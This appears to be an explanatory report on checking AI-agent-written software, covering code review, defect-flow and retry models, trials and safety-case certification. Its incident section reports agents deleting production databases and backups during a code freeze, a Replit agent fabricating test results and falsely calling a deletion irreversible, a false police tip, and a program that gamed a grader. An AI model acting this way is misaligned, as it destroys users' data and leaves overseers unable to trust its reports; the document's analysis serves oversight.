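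Models share some of their errors, so a reviewer from the same model family as the writer might miss more bugs. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Pull request authors made a change after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on human-written code. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both. The gap could come from shared blind spots or from agents' bugs being harder to find.

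*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reviewer's skill mattered more than its model family. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and could rewrite them, without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
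| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 working programs and fixing only three. A reviewer from another company can therefore do harm if it is weaker than the writer and can edit the code.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7%. But combining the two models was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, and a small outside model did no better than the original one. Dong found a much larger gap on scientific code, where the model that wrote the code had a defect detection rate 47 percentage points lower than the outside auditor's. The outside auditor also raised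 twice as many false alarms.

None of these experiments separates family from ability. They support choosing the most capable reviewer first, and a different model for any second review.

### Agents that diagnose incidents

After release, a monitoring agent reads logs and measurements, decides whether something is wrong, looks for the cause and proposes a repair. Real incidents are even rarer than defective changes. A check that runs every minute runs 43,200 times in a 30-day month. A false alarm once in a thousand runs adds up to about 43 a month. For a service with two real incidents a month, the check's precision is below 5% even if it catches both.

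A diagnosis is harder to score than an alarm. *TriCalRAG* (2026) asks models whether a few lines of a log show a problem, what caused it and how to fix it, but it scores only the answer to the first question. An agent can also name the right cause for a bad reason, such as by always blaming the part that fails most often. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores the evidence or the chain of causes that the agent gives in each of 503 cases. In two competitions, 6,093 teams used the benchmark.

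*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) contains 754 recorded incidents covering 57 types of fault. Agents choose which diagnostic tools to use, and researchers can see whether an agent failed to collect evidence, to trace the fault from one service to another, or to confirm the cause. Using recorded incidents makes the comparison between agents fair, but it can't show what a proposed repair would have done to the live system. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents continuously as a service changes, which is closer to real operations.

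A bad repair can cause a new incident. According to LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly tried to fix an infrastructure problem by deleting and rebuilding an entire production environment. AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, while insiders said the agent had made the decision on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the agent could not have acted on its decision without permission.

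### Deleted data and false reports

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent had also fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers databases, and Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried it and recovered the data. After an incident, people need to check the state of the system directly instead of asking the agent that caused it.

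Later cases were harder to reverse. In April 2026, a Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent had found an access key in the company's code and deleted the backups too. No human monitor can step in that quickly. A fixed policy on the agent's actions could have blocked the command, and a backup that could not be deleted with that key would have limited the damage.

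In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the show could not air.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Its count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

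### Staged release, detection delay and reversibility

A team can limit the damage from a faulty version by releasing it to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and a new version fails on one in 10,000. If the team needs three hours to notice the fault and restore the old version, a full release causes 300 failures, while a release to 1% of users causes three.

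A small release also provides less evidence. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, the 3/n rule says the team needs 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes three hours at 1% of traffic, and longer if the failure resembles errors that happen anyway. If the fault takes weeks to notice, staged release doesn't help, because by then everyone has the new version.

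Some failures produce no error message. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

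The form worked and the site accepted the tip, so nothing had gone wrong technically. To detect the mistake, a monitor would have had to judge whether the model should have submitted the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact, but Anthropic could not roll back the tip and could only tell the police that it was false. An action that can't be undone has to be checked beforehand, for example by requiring a person's approval or by letting the agent practise on a copy of the site.

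### Evidence files

Judgements like these are hard to check automatically, but a machine can check some of the evidence behind them. Niko Matsakis, who works on Rust at Amazon, proposes a way to do this in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026). When an agent decides that a program meets a requirement, it must write an evidence file containing its reasoning and the inputs it used, such as the relevant function and tests. Every change to the program then triggers an automatic check that the file exists and that the inputs match the current code. If someone edits the function, the check fails until an agent has reconsidered the judgement.

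The check doesn't cover the reasoning. In the example of the shop that offers free shipping on orders over €50, the agent wrongly uses the total before the voucher. Its evidence file could quote the function and the test accurately, explain that both use that total, and pass the check. But the misreading would then be in plain language, so an employee who knows the rule could spot it without reading any code.

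Matsakis also wants other agents to reread old evidence files, even if nothing has changed. As models improve, they should find errors that earlier ones missed, and Matsakis calls this gradual improvement a "correctness ratchet". This works only if the later agents are right more often than the ones they correct.

Dong's experiments show how fixed checks and model judgements can complement each other. A program that traced every number in a scientific report to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result. A model flagged 23 of those 25.

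### Checking the checker

A team can estimate its reviewer's detection rate by adding known defects to the changes it reviews, then removing those defects before release. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100 seeded defects, its detection rate for defects of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. If it also finds 40 real bugs over the same period, there were probably about 50 in total, so it missed about ten.

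This estimate assumes that the seeded defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If a team seeds bugs like those in Farrag's programs, it might measure a detection rate of 99% for a reviewer that misses half of the real bugs that get past the team's tests. Old bugs that human reviewers missed are better ones to seed. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so a good result on seeded defects doesn't guarantee the same performance in ordinary work.

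Comparing two reviewers' findings can give an estimate of how many bugs remain, without seeded defects. Suppose the first finds 30 bugs, the second finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second found 40% of the first one's bugs, so its 20 are probably about 40% of the total, which gives 50. Together they found 38, leaving about 12. But if the reviewers tend to find the same bugs, they might have 18 in common. The same calculation then gives a total of about 33, of which they found 32, so the code looks almost clean when many bugs may remain. Two copies of one model are especially likely to produce this error.

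Adding more agents to a review doesn't eliminate false findings. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to find objections, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. When a reviewer's claim can be tested by running the code, the test is better evidence than another reviewer's opinion.

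People can also check a random sample of the reviewer's decisions. Estimating precision from flagged changes takes little work. Finding missed defects takes much more, because in the opening example only about one unflagged change in 220 is defective. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are defective, people would have to examine about 300 unflagged changes and find nothing wrong. They would also have to be good at recognizing defects. Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in LeadDev, asked students to repair a security flaw with a coding assistant, and about 80% lost marks because they believed its confident explanation of a fix that did not work.

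The labels that mark programs as correct or incorrect also need checking. When Farrag scored the models with the original benchmark's method, they appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs, compared with 5.9% after Farrag had corrected the labels. Many of the "correct" programs had bugs, and for one group the benchmark's code never ran the tests that should have caught them. If only the cases where the reviewer disagrees with the label are rechecked, every correction raises the reviewer's score. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11, including those of three patches that had wrongly been counted as correct.

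## Analysing a development process run by agents

When agents write, test and review code, the number of defects that reach users depends on which mistakes the agents make, which of those mistakes each check can detect, and what the agents do after a check fails. Nobody can therefore predict that number from the error rate of one check alone.

### How defects get through

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes a process in which a person explains what the software is for and an agent drafts the specification. Other agents generate the code and the tests, an agent decides which builds may go forward, and a person approves the release. Incidents and complaints lead to new requirements and repairs. An agent may misread a requirement, make a coding error, or deploy a correct program with the wrong settings. Repairs can also add defects. If one repair in five adds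 a new defect, fixing 100 defects takes about 125 repairs.

A defect-flow model counts how many defects enter at each stage and how many each check removes. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team this way. Tests run first, then reviewers look for bugs the tests missed, and then a specialist agent looks for remaining security bugs. A manager could use such a model to compare the benefit of adding tests with that of adding a reviewer. But the simulated tests are equally likely to catch any given bug, whereas real bugs that get past one check are often hard for the next check to catch as well.

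Suppose agents make 10,000 changes. In 500 of them the agent misreads the requirement, and in another 500 it makes a coding error. The tests catch 90% of the coding errors but none of the misreadings, because the agent that wrote the tests misread the requirement in the same way. Review and a staged release each catch 90% of the coding errors and 10% of the misreadings that reach them.

| After | Misreadings left | Coding errors left | Total left | Total predicted from average rates |
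|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tests | 500 | 50 | 550 | 550 |
| Review | 450 | 5 | 455 | 275 |
| Staged release | 405 | about 1 | about 406 | 138 |

If the team measured each check separately on the original mix of defects, it would find that the tests miss 55% and the other two checks miss 50% each. Multiplying these rates gives 138 remaining defects, but almost three times as many actually remain. Another check like the last two would remove only about 40 more. If agents instead asked users about unclear requirements before writing code, and this prevented half of the misreadings, only about 203 defects would remain.

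A team that can't sort its defects by type can still measure how far two checks depend on each other. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, write the chance that both checks accept a wrong program as

f₁f₂ + D,

where f₁ and f₂ are the chances that each accepts it, and D is the extra chance due to shared errors. They measured this for small language models that judged repaired Python functions. Their figures imply that two Qwen models each accepted roughly 10% of the wrong programs, so both would accept about 1% if their errors were independent. In fact both accepted about 7%, though with only 30 tasks the true excess could be close to zero or twice as large. A DeepSeek model's errors were nearly independent of the larger Qwen model's, but it accepted over half of the wrong programs, so that pair would still have let through about 5%.

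### Retrying until something passes

An agent whose work fails a check usually tries again. Let c be the chance that an attempt is right and q the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and assume that right work always passes. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The agent produces right work, which passes, with probability c.
- It produces wrong work that passes, with probability (1 − c)q.
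- It produces wrong work that fails, with probability (1 − c)(1 − q), and tries again.

If the agent continues until something passes, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

(1 − c)q / (c + (1 − c)q).

Suppose a check accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work. If an agent gets a task right half the time, about 5% of the accepted work is wrong. If it gets a task right 5% of the time, about 49% is wrong. The check is equally good in both cases, but on the harder task it rejects about nine wrong programs for every one it accepts, compared with about one on the easier task.

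Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models of varying ability generate many solutions to each task in two benchmarks of short programs. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests on a much larger test suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

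Retrying can do more harm than good even if computing is free. If a wrong program does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the average value of an attempt is c − k(1 − c)q. This is negative for the harder task above when k exceeds about 1.05, and for the easier one when k exceeds 20. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard ones.

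The number of attempts therefore helps indicate how likely passing work is to be wrong. Suppose half of a team's tasks are like the easier one and half are like the harder one. Then about 12% of the work that passes on the first attempt is wrong, compared with 48% of the work that passes on the tenth. A team that records attempts can send work that passes only after many attempts to a person for review.

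Rerunning a check on unchanged code causes a similar problem if the result varies. Suppose a timing bug makes a test fail in 95% of runs. An agent that runs the test up to 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every run, along with the versions of the code, the check and the environment. It accepts reruns after a problem such as a server timeout if the record shows that the code and the check were the same each time.

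Agents also revise earlier attempts, and a revision can break correct code. Let p be the chance that the current code is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs wrong code, and β the chance that it breaks correct code. One more revision changes p by (1 − p)α − pβ, so it lowers p when p is above α/(α + β).

Gao and colleagues had a small open-weight model revise 30 functions three times, whether or not they needed it. With up-to-date test reports, 82% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67% after two and 69% after three, although 85% had been correct at some point. In a second experiment, the model was told it could return the code unchanged. With up-to-date reports, it repaired 113 of 135 wrong programs and broke 5 of 135 correct ones. At those rates, another revision helps on average only if the code has less than a 96% chance of already being correct.

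Outdated test reports did more damage. A larger model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received a report from an earlier, faulty version, compared with 4 when the report was current. In one case, the smaller model had corrected a cipher that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, and the old report led it to restore the 12. Gao and colleagues propose attaching a fingerprint of the tested code to every report and keeping the last version that passed. In a direct comparison, these safeguards prevented all 13 breakages of correct programs, but the model repaired 93 wrong programs instead of 100. Current agents are far more capable than these models, so the rates will differ, but the programs broken and repaired can be compared in the same way.

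### Markov chains and model checkers

The retry loop is a simple Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. It has one working state and two final ones, "accepted and right" and "accepted and wrong". A realistic workflow would have more working states, such as planning, editing, testing and waiting for review. If Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving between working states and I is the identity matrix, then (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each working state before the work ends. For the harder task, Q is the single number 0.9025, so the agent makes an average of 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3 attempts.

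Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm take a model of this kind and a property written in formal logic, and compute the probability that the property holds. An example property is that the agent has less than a 5% chance of getting wrong work accepted within three attempts. The easier task satisfies this property, with a 4.3% chance that wrong work is accepted and an 85% chance that right work is. The harder task violates it, with a 12.9% chance that wrong work is accepted and a 13.6% chance that right work is. In the remaining 73.5% of cases, nothing passes. Stopping after three attempts therefore reduces wrong work, but 49% of what the agent delivers on the harder task is still wrong.

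If the workflow includes choices, such as whether to retry, switch models or ask a person, it is modelled as a Markov decision process, and the checker finds the best and worst results that any strategy could produce. *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System* (2026) uses PRISM this way to analyse a process with explore, implement, verify and review stages. It compares ways of dividing the work between people and agents, depending on whether a team prioritises saving resources or assurance. The researchers chose the probabilities by hand, so they conclude only that the division of work matters and do not recommend a particular one.

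*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead estimates the probabilities from records of what agents did. Its tool, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, counts the moves between them, and tests whether a Markov chain fits the data. For seven simulated agent systems, its predictions of the chance of success within a given number of steps were off by at most about five percentage points. But the simulated records were generated from Markov chains, so this result doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

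The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes two related systems. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs, with statistical bounds on the estimates, and AgentGuard keeps updating its model while the agent works. None of the studies in the survey's main selection used PRISM-style properties to check an agent's plans.

These methods have several limits, the first of which is that the probabilities they use are hard to estimate precisely. By the 3/n rule, showing that q is below 1% takes about 300 changes known to be wrong, and the check must reject all of them. If a team knows only that q is between 2% and 10%, the share of wrong work on the harder task could be anywhere from 28% to 66%. Storm can calculate with such ranges, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for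 AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds that hold however strongly the errors are related. For example, if two filters each miss 5% of leaks, both miss the same leak 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are not.

Modelling an agent as a Markov chain also requires assuming that the next step depends only on the current state, but an agent's next step may depend on anything in its conversation so far. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) obtains exact results with Storm by giving the language model only a description of the current state at each step, but coding agents do not work that way. Engineers can include recent history in each state, but ten states and a memory of five steps give 100,000 possible histories. It can also be hard to notice that a chain needs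 more history. The TraceToChain experiments included 15 sets of records generated so that the next step depended on more than the current state. A separate test for memory detected this in all 15 sets, while comparing predicted and actual times to success detected it in none.

Estimates also go out of date when the model behind the agents changes. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used it. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and most named Opus 4.8 instead.

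Agents may also adapt to the checks, so q is not a fixed property of a check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a task to write a fluid flow simulator. The automatic grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that did no simulation. The program instead evaluated formulas printed in the task description and set one of the graded error measures to zero. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, so q measured on their work could be close to zero. It would be much higher for an agent that had learned to look for the shortcut.

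### Randomised trials

Researchers can also compare real work with and without agents. In a randomised trial, they assign AI use by chance, so the keenest developers or the easiest tasks can't systematically end up in one group.

The best-known trial is by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, and developers who could use it mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), so self-reports are poor evidence of speed.

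METR's participants were experts in code they knew well, and the result doesn't apply to everyone. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies, where AI increased productivity by 26% on average but mainly helped junior developers.

METR (2026) repeated its experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who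 ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data and estimated a speed-up of 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter.

These trials measured speed rather than defects. Some of METR's participants said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so finishing a task faster did not always produce the same result. A trial that measured defects would have to follow the finished code for months and, if defects are rare, include far more tasks.

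### Projects before and after adopting agents

Most projects that adopt agents are not randomly assigned to do so. Researchers can instead compare how these projects change after adoption with how similar projects without agents change over the same period. If commits rise by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect is the difference of 40 percentage points. This method assumes that the adopting projects would have changed as much as the others if they had not adopted agents.

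*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied 518 open-source projects. In 401 of them, agents were the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. The other 117 had already used AI-assisted editors such as Cursor.

| Estimated change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool | AI editor already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
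| Warnings from code-analysis tools | +18% | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. In the second column, only the change in complexity is statistically significant. Complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Neither quality measure counts defects. Complex code may be harder to maintain without being wrong, and agents may find it easier to follow than people do.

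*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, found a similar pattern, with a large but temporary gain in speed and lasting increases of 30% in warnings and 41% in complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and re-examines the later study's projects by whether they contained instructions for AI tools, such as a file of coding rules. Among projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them. The files may help, or careful teams may be more likely to write them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

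The suspension of Fable 5 was closer to random assignment, because developers didn't choose when to lose the model. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Hua compared the 297 affected developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the share of pull requests merged within a week was an increase of only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Five ordinary model upgrades did not raise this share.

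Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. But more than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the pull request's author merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied. A better model might also have produced fewer hidden defects or handled harder tasks, and the merge rate would not reflect either.

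### Tracing later fixes

Researchers find defects that were missed before merging by looking for later repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, collected 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from popular projects. They searched for fixes to the same files within 30 days, then used people and a language model to decide whether each fix repaired the original change. They found that 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the human ones needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the original change.

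A change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. The retry effect would produce this pattern, but so would large or difficult tasks.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite, that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug. It used an algorithm to trace lines repaired in bug fixes back to the changes that introduced them. Both results could be right, because the studies count different events. Agents might get easier tasks, which would make their work look better, or people might examine agents' work more closely, which would expose more of its bugs. Neither method counts defects that nobody has fixed. The odds ratio is also based on agents from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

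The labels "agent" and "human" are unreliable as well. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its account name alone found 3.3% of them. If a study's human changes include unlabelled agent work, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Pull request size can also distort comparisons between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that it largely accounted for apparent differences in the quality of their code.

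### Two research agendas

In August 2026, the Computing Community Consortium, which organises discussions of research priorities in computing, published *Beyond Code*, the report of a workshop on AI-built software. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) give nine findings and nine recommendations. They warn that people can't audit code as fast as agents produce it, and that agents can write large test suites with high coverage that confirm the wrong behaviour. They also warn that agents may each complete their own task correctly while the combined system is slow, inaccurate or unsafe. If no person wrote the code, there may be no one who remembers why it works the way it does.

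The workshop participants recommend research on models that ask users about unclear requirements, and on tools that record how and why each requirement became a specification. They also recommend that agents exchange work through formal interfaces instead of ordinary language, and that one model write the code while different models look for ways to break it. These recommendations rest on the participants' judgement rather than new experiments. The field is also moving quickly. The workshop report describes AI as mostly confined to localised code generation under human supervision, but by July agents had translated the whole of Bun into Rust.

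The roadmap by Brun and colleagues focuses on joining three steps: writing the specification with the user, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Each step should produce information for the others. A failed proof may reveal an error in the code, or a counterexample may show that the specification is wrong. The code generator could also favour programs that are easier to prove correct. Users could express what they want through conversation, examples, an existing program, or screenshots and videos, instead of having to write logic.

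In 2025, Brun and colleagues expected this vision to become feasible within five to ten years. Agents have since become much better at the second and third steps. In the example of 10,000 changes, perfect proofs after the tests would remove the remaining 50 coding errors but leave all 500 misreadings, because the agent would prove its code against a specification that contains the same misreading. Finding the misreadings requires showing users specific cases in the first step, such as a €60 order with a €15 voucher, and asking what should happen.

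## Assurance cases and certification

Somebody has to decide whether the software is safe enough to use, even with a good estimate of how many defects reach users. Developers often justify that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that standards already require safety cases for railways and cars, and increasingly for medical devices.

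An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The case also states its assumptions and lists its defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds side claims, which justify a step in the argument, for example by explaining why the sub-claims together are enough.

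### A case for a braking system

Suppose a coding agent has written the control code for an emergency brake, and a neural network estimates the distance to pedestrians from camera images. The top claim of the assurance case is that the brake is acceptably safe as a backup for an attentive driver, in daylight on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. The argument can reuse the earlier braking contract, under which the car stops in time if it brakes at 8 m/s² and no distance estimate is more than 3 metres too high.

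| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A car that follows the braking rule stops in time if the estimates and brakes are good enough | Machine-checked proof about the equations of motion | Proof |
| The agent's code follows the braking rule | Machine-checked proof against a formal specification | Proof |
| The estimates are good enough in at least 99.9% of encounters | 3,000 independent test encounters without a larger error | Statistics |
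| The brakes are good enough in at least 99.9% of emergency stops | 3,000 independent test stops without a failure | Statistics |
| The system warns the driver and switches off in rain or darkness | Rain and light sensors, read by verified code | Run-time check |
| The specification, equations and test conditions match real driving | Review by engineers who know the car | Judgement |

Together, the two statistical results imply that the estimates and the brakes are both good enough in at least 99.8% of encounters. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A brake that might fail in one in 500 encounters would be unacceptable in a driverless car, but it could still help a driver who has failed to notice someone. The two proofs add nothing to this failure rate if the judgement in the last row is right.

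Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence in an assurance case by asking whether the conclusion follows logically from the sub-claims, how probable the claims are, whether the case survives a determined search for objections, and what risks remain.

### Defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge. The braking case has at least one of each type:

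- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. The car might brake hard for a shadow, and the car behind might hit it. None of the six sub-claims rules this out.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The 3,000 test encounters might all come from one city, or the developers might have tuned the network on them.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from evidence to claim. The proof assumes full braking from the first instant, but real brakes take time to build up pressure.

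Engineers can refute a defeater, or they can accept that it is right and either fix the problem or record it as a residual doubt. In Assurance 2.0, the approach Bloomfield and Rushby use, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges and every claim above it unsupported, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains.

Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 4 metres in that time. The braking rule has no margin for this, so the engineers have to make the car brake when the estimated distance is 34 metres instead of 30. An agent can probably redo the two proofs quickly, but the network now has to be accurate at a greater distance, so it needs new tests.

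*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and potential impact of each defeater, including those the engineers dismiss. If someone later fits different brakes, a reviewer can use these records to find every decision that depended on the 0.2 seconds.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The case above devotes one row to the camera network, which is the hardest part to justify. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a process and reusable argument patterns for such components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside development:

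1. **Scoping.** The engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide what the network must contribute. Here, it must not overestimate the distance by more than 3 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as 99.9% of encounters, across different clothing, postures and light levels. They also have to show that these requirements are the right ones.
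3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and justify that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the network, test it, and record why they chose this design and these settings.
5. **Verification.** They check the network against the requirements from stage 2, using data that played no part in development. They can also use formal verification where it is feasible.
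6. **Deployment.** They integrate the network into the car, test the whole system, and plan how it will detect and tolerate the network's errors.

When engineers find a problem at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the network misses people in dark coats, the engineers may need to collect more data or narrow the requirement.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for that one learned component. AMLAS specifies what engineers must justify but doesn't set a universal threshold for data or accuracy. It also takes the car's safety requirements as an input, so an error in those requirements can pass through all six stages.

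### The rules in late 2026

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles and describes properties that can support a safety argument. The contents list in the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) includes clauses on deriving safety requirements, architectural and development measures, and data. The document also covers how manufacturers monitor the system in operation and make any updates. ISO has marked it for revision since February 2026.

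Aviation has detailed guidance but no final rule. In a concept paper published in March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, such as ranges of brightness and camera blur. Applicants must then derive requirements for safety, performance, monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They must also specify the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. EASA may accept some overlap between these sets at lower levels of criticality.

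EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the regulations would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

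An industry standard is also late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019, under the name ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

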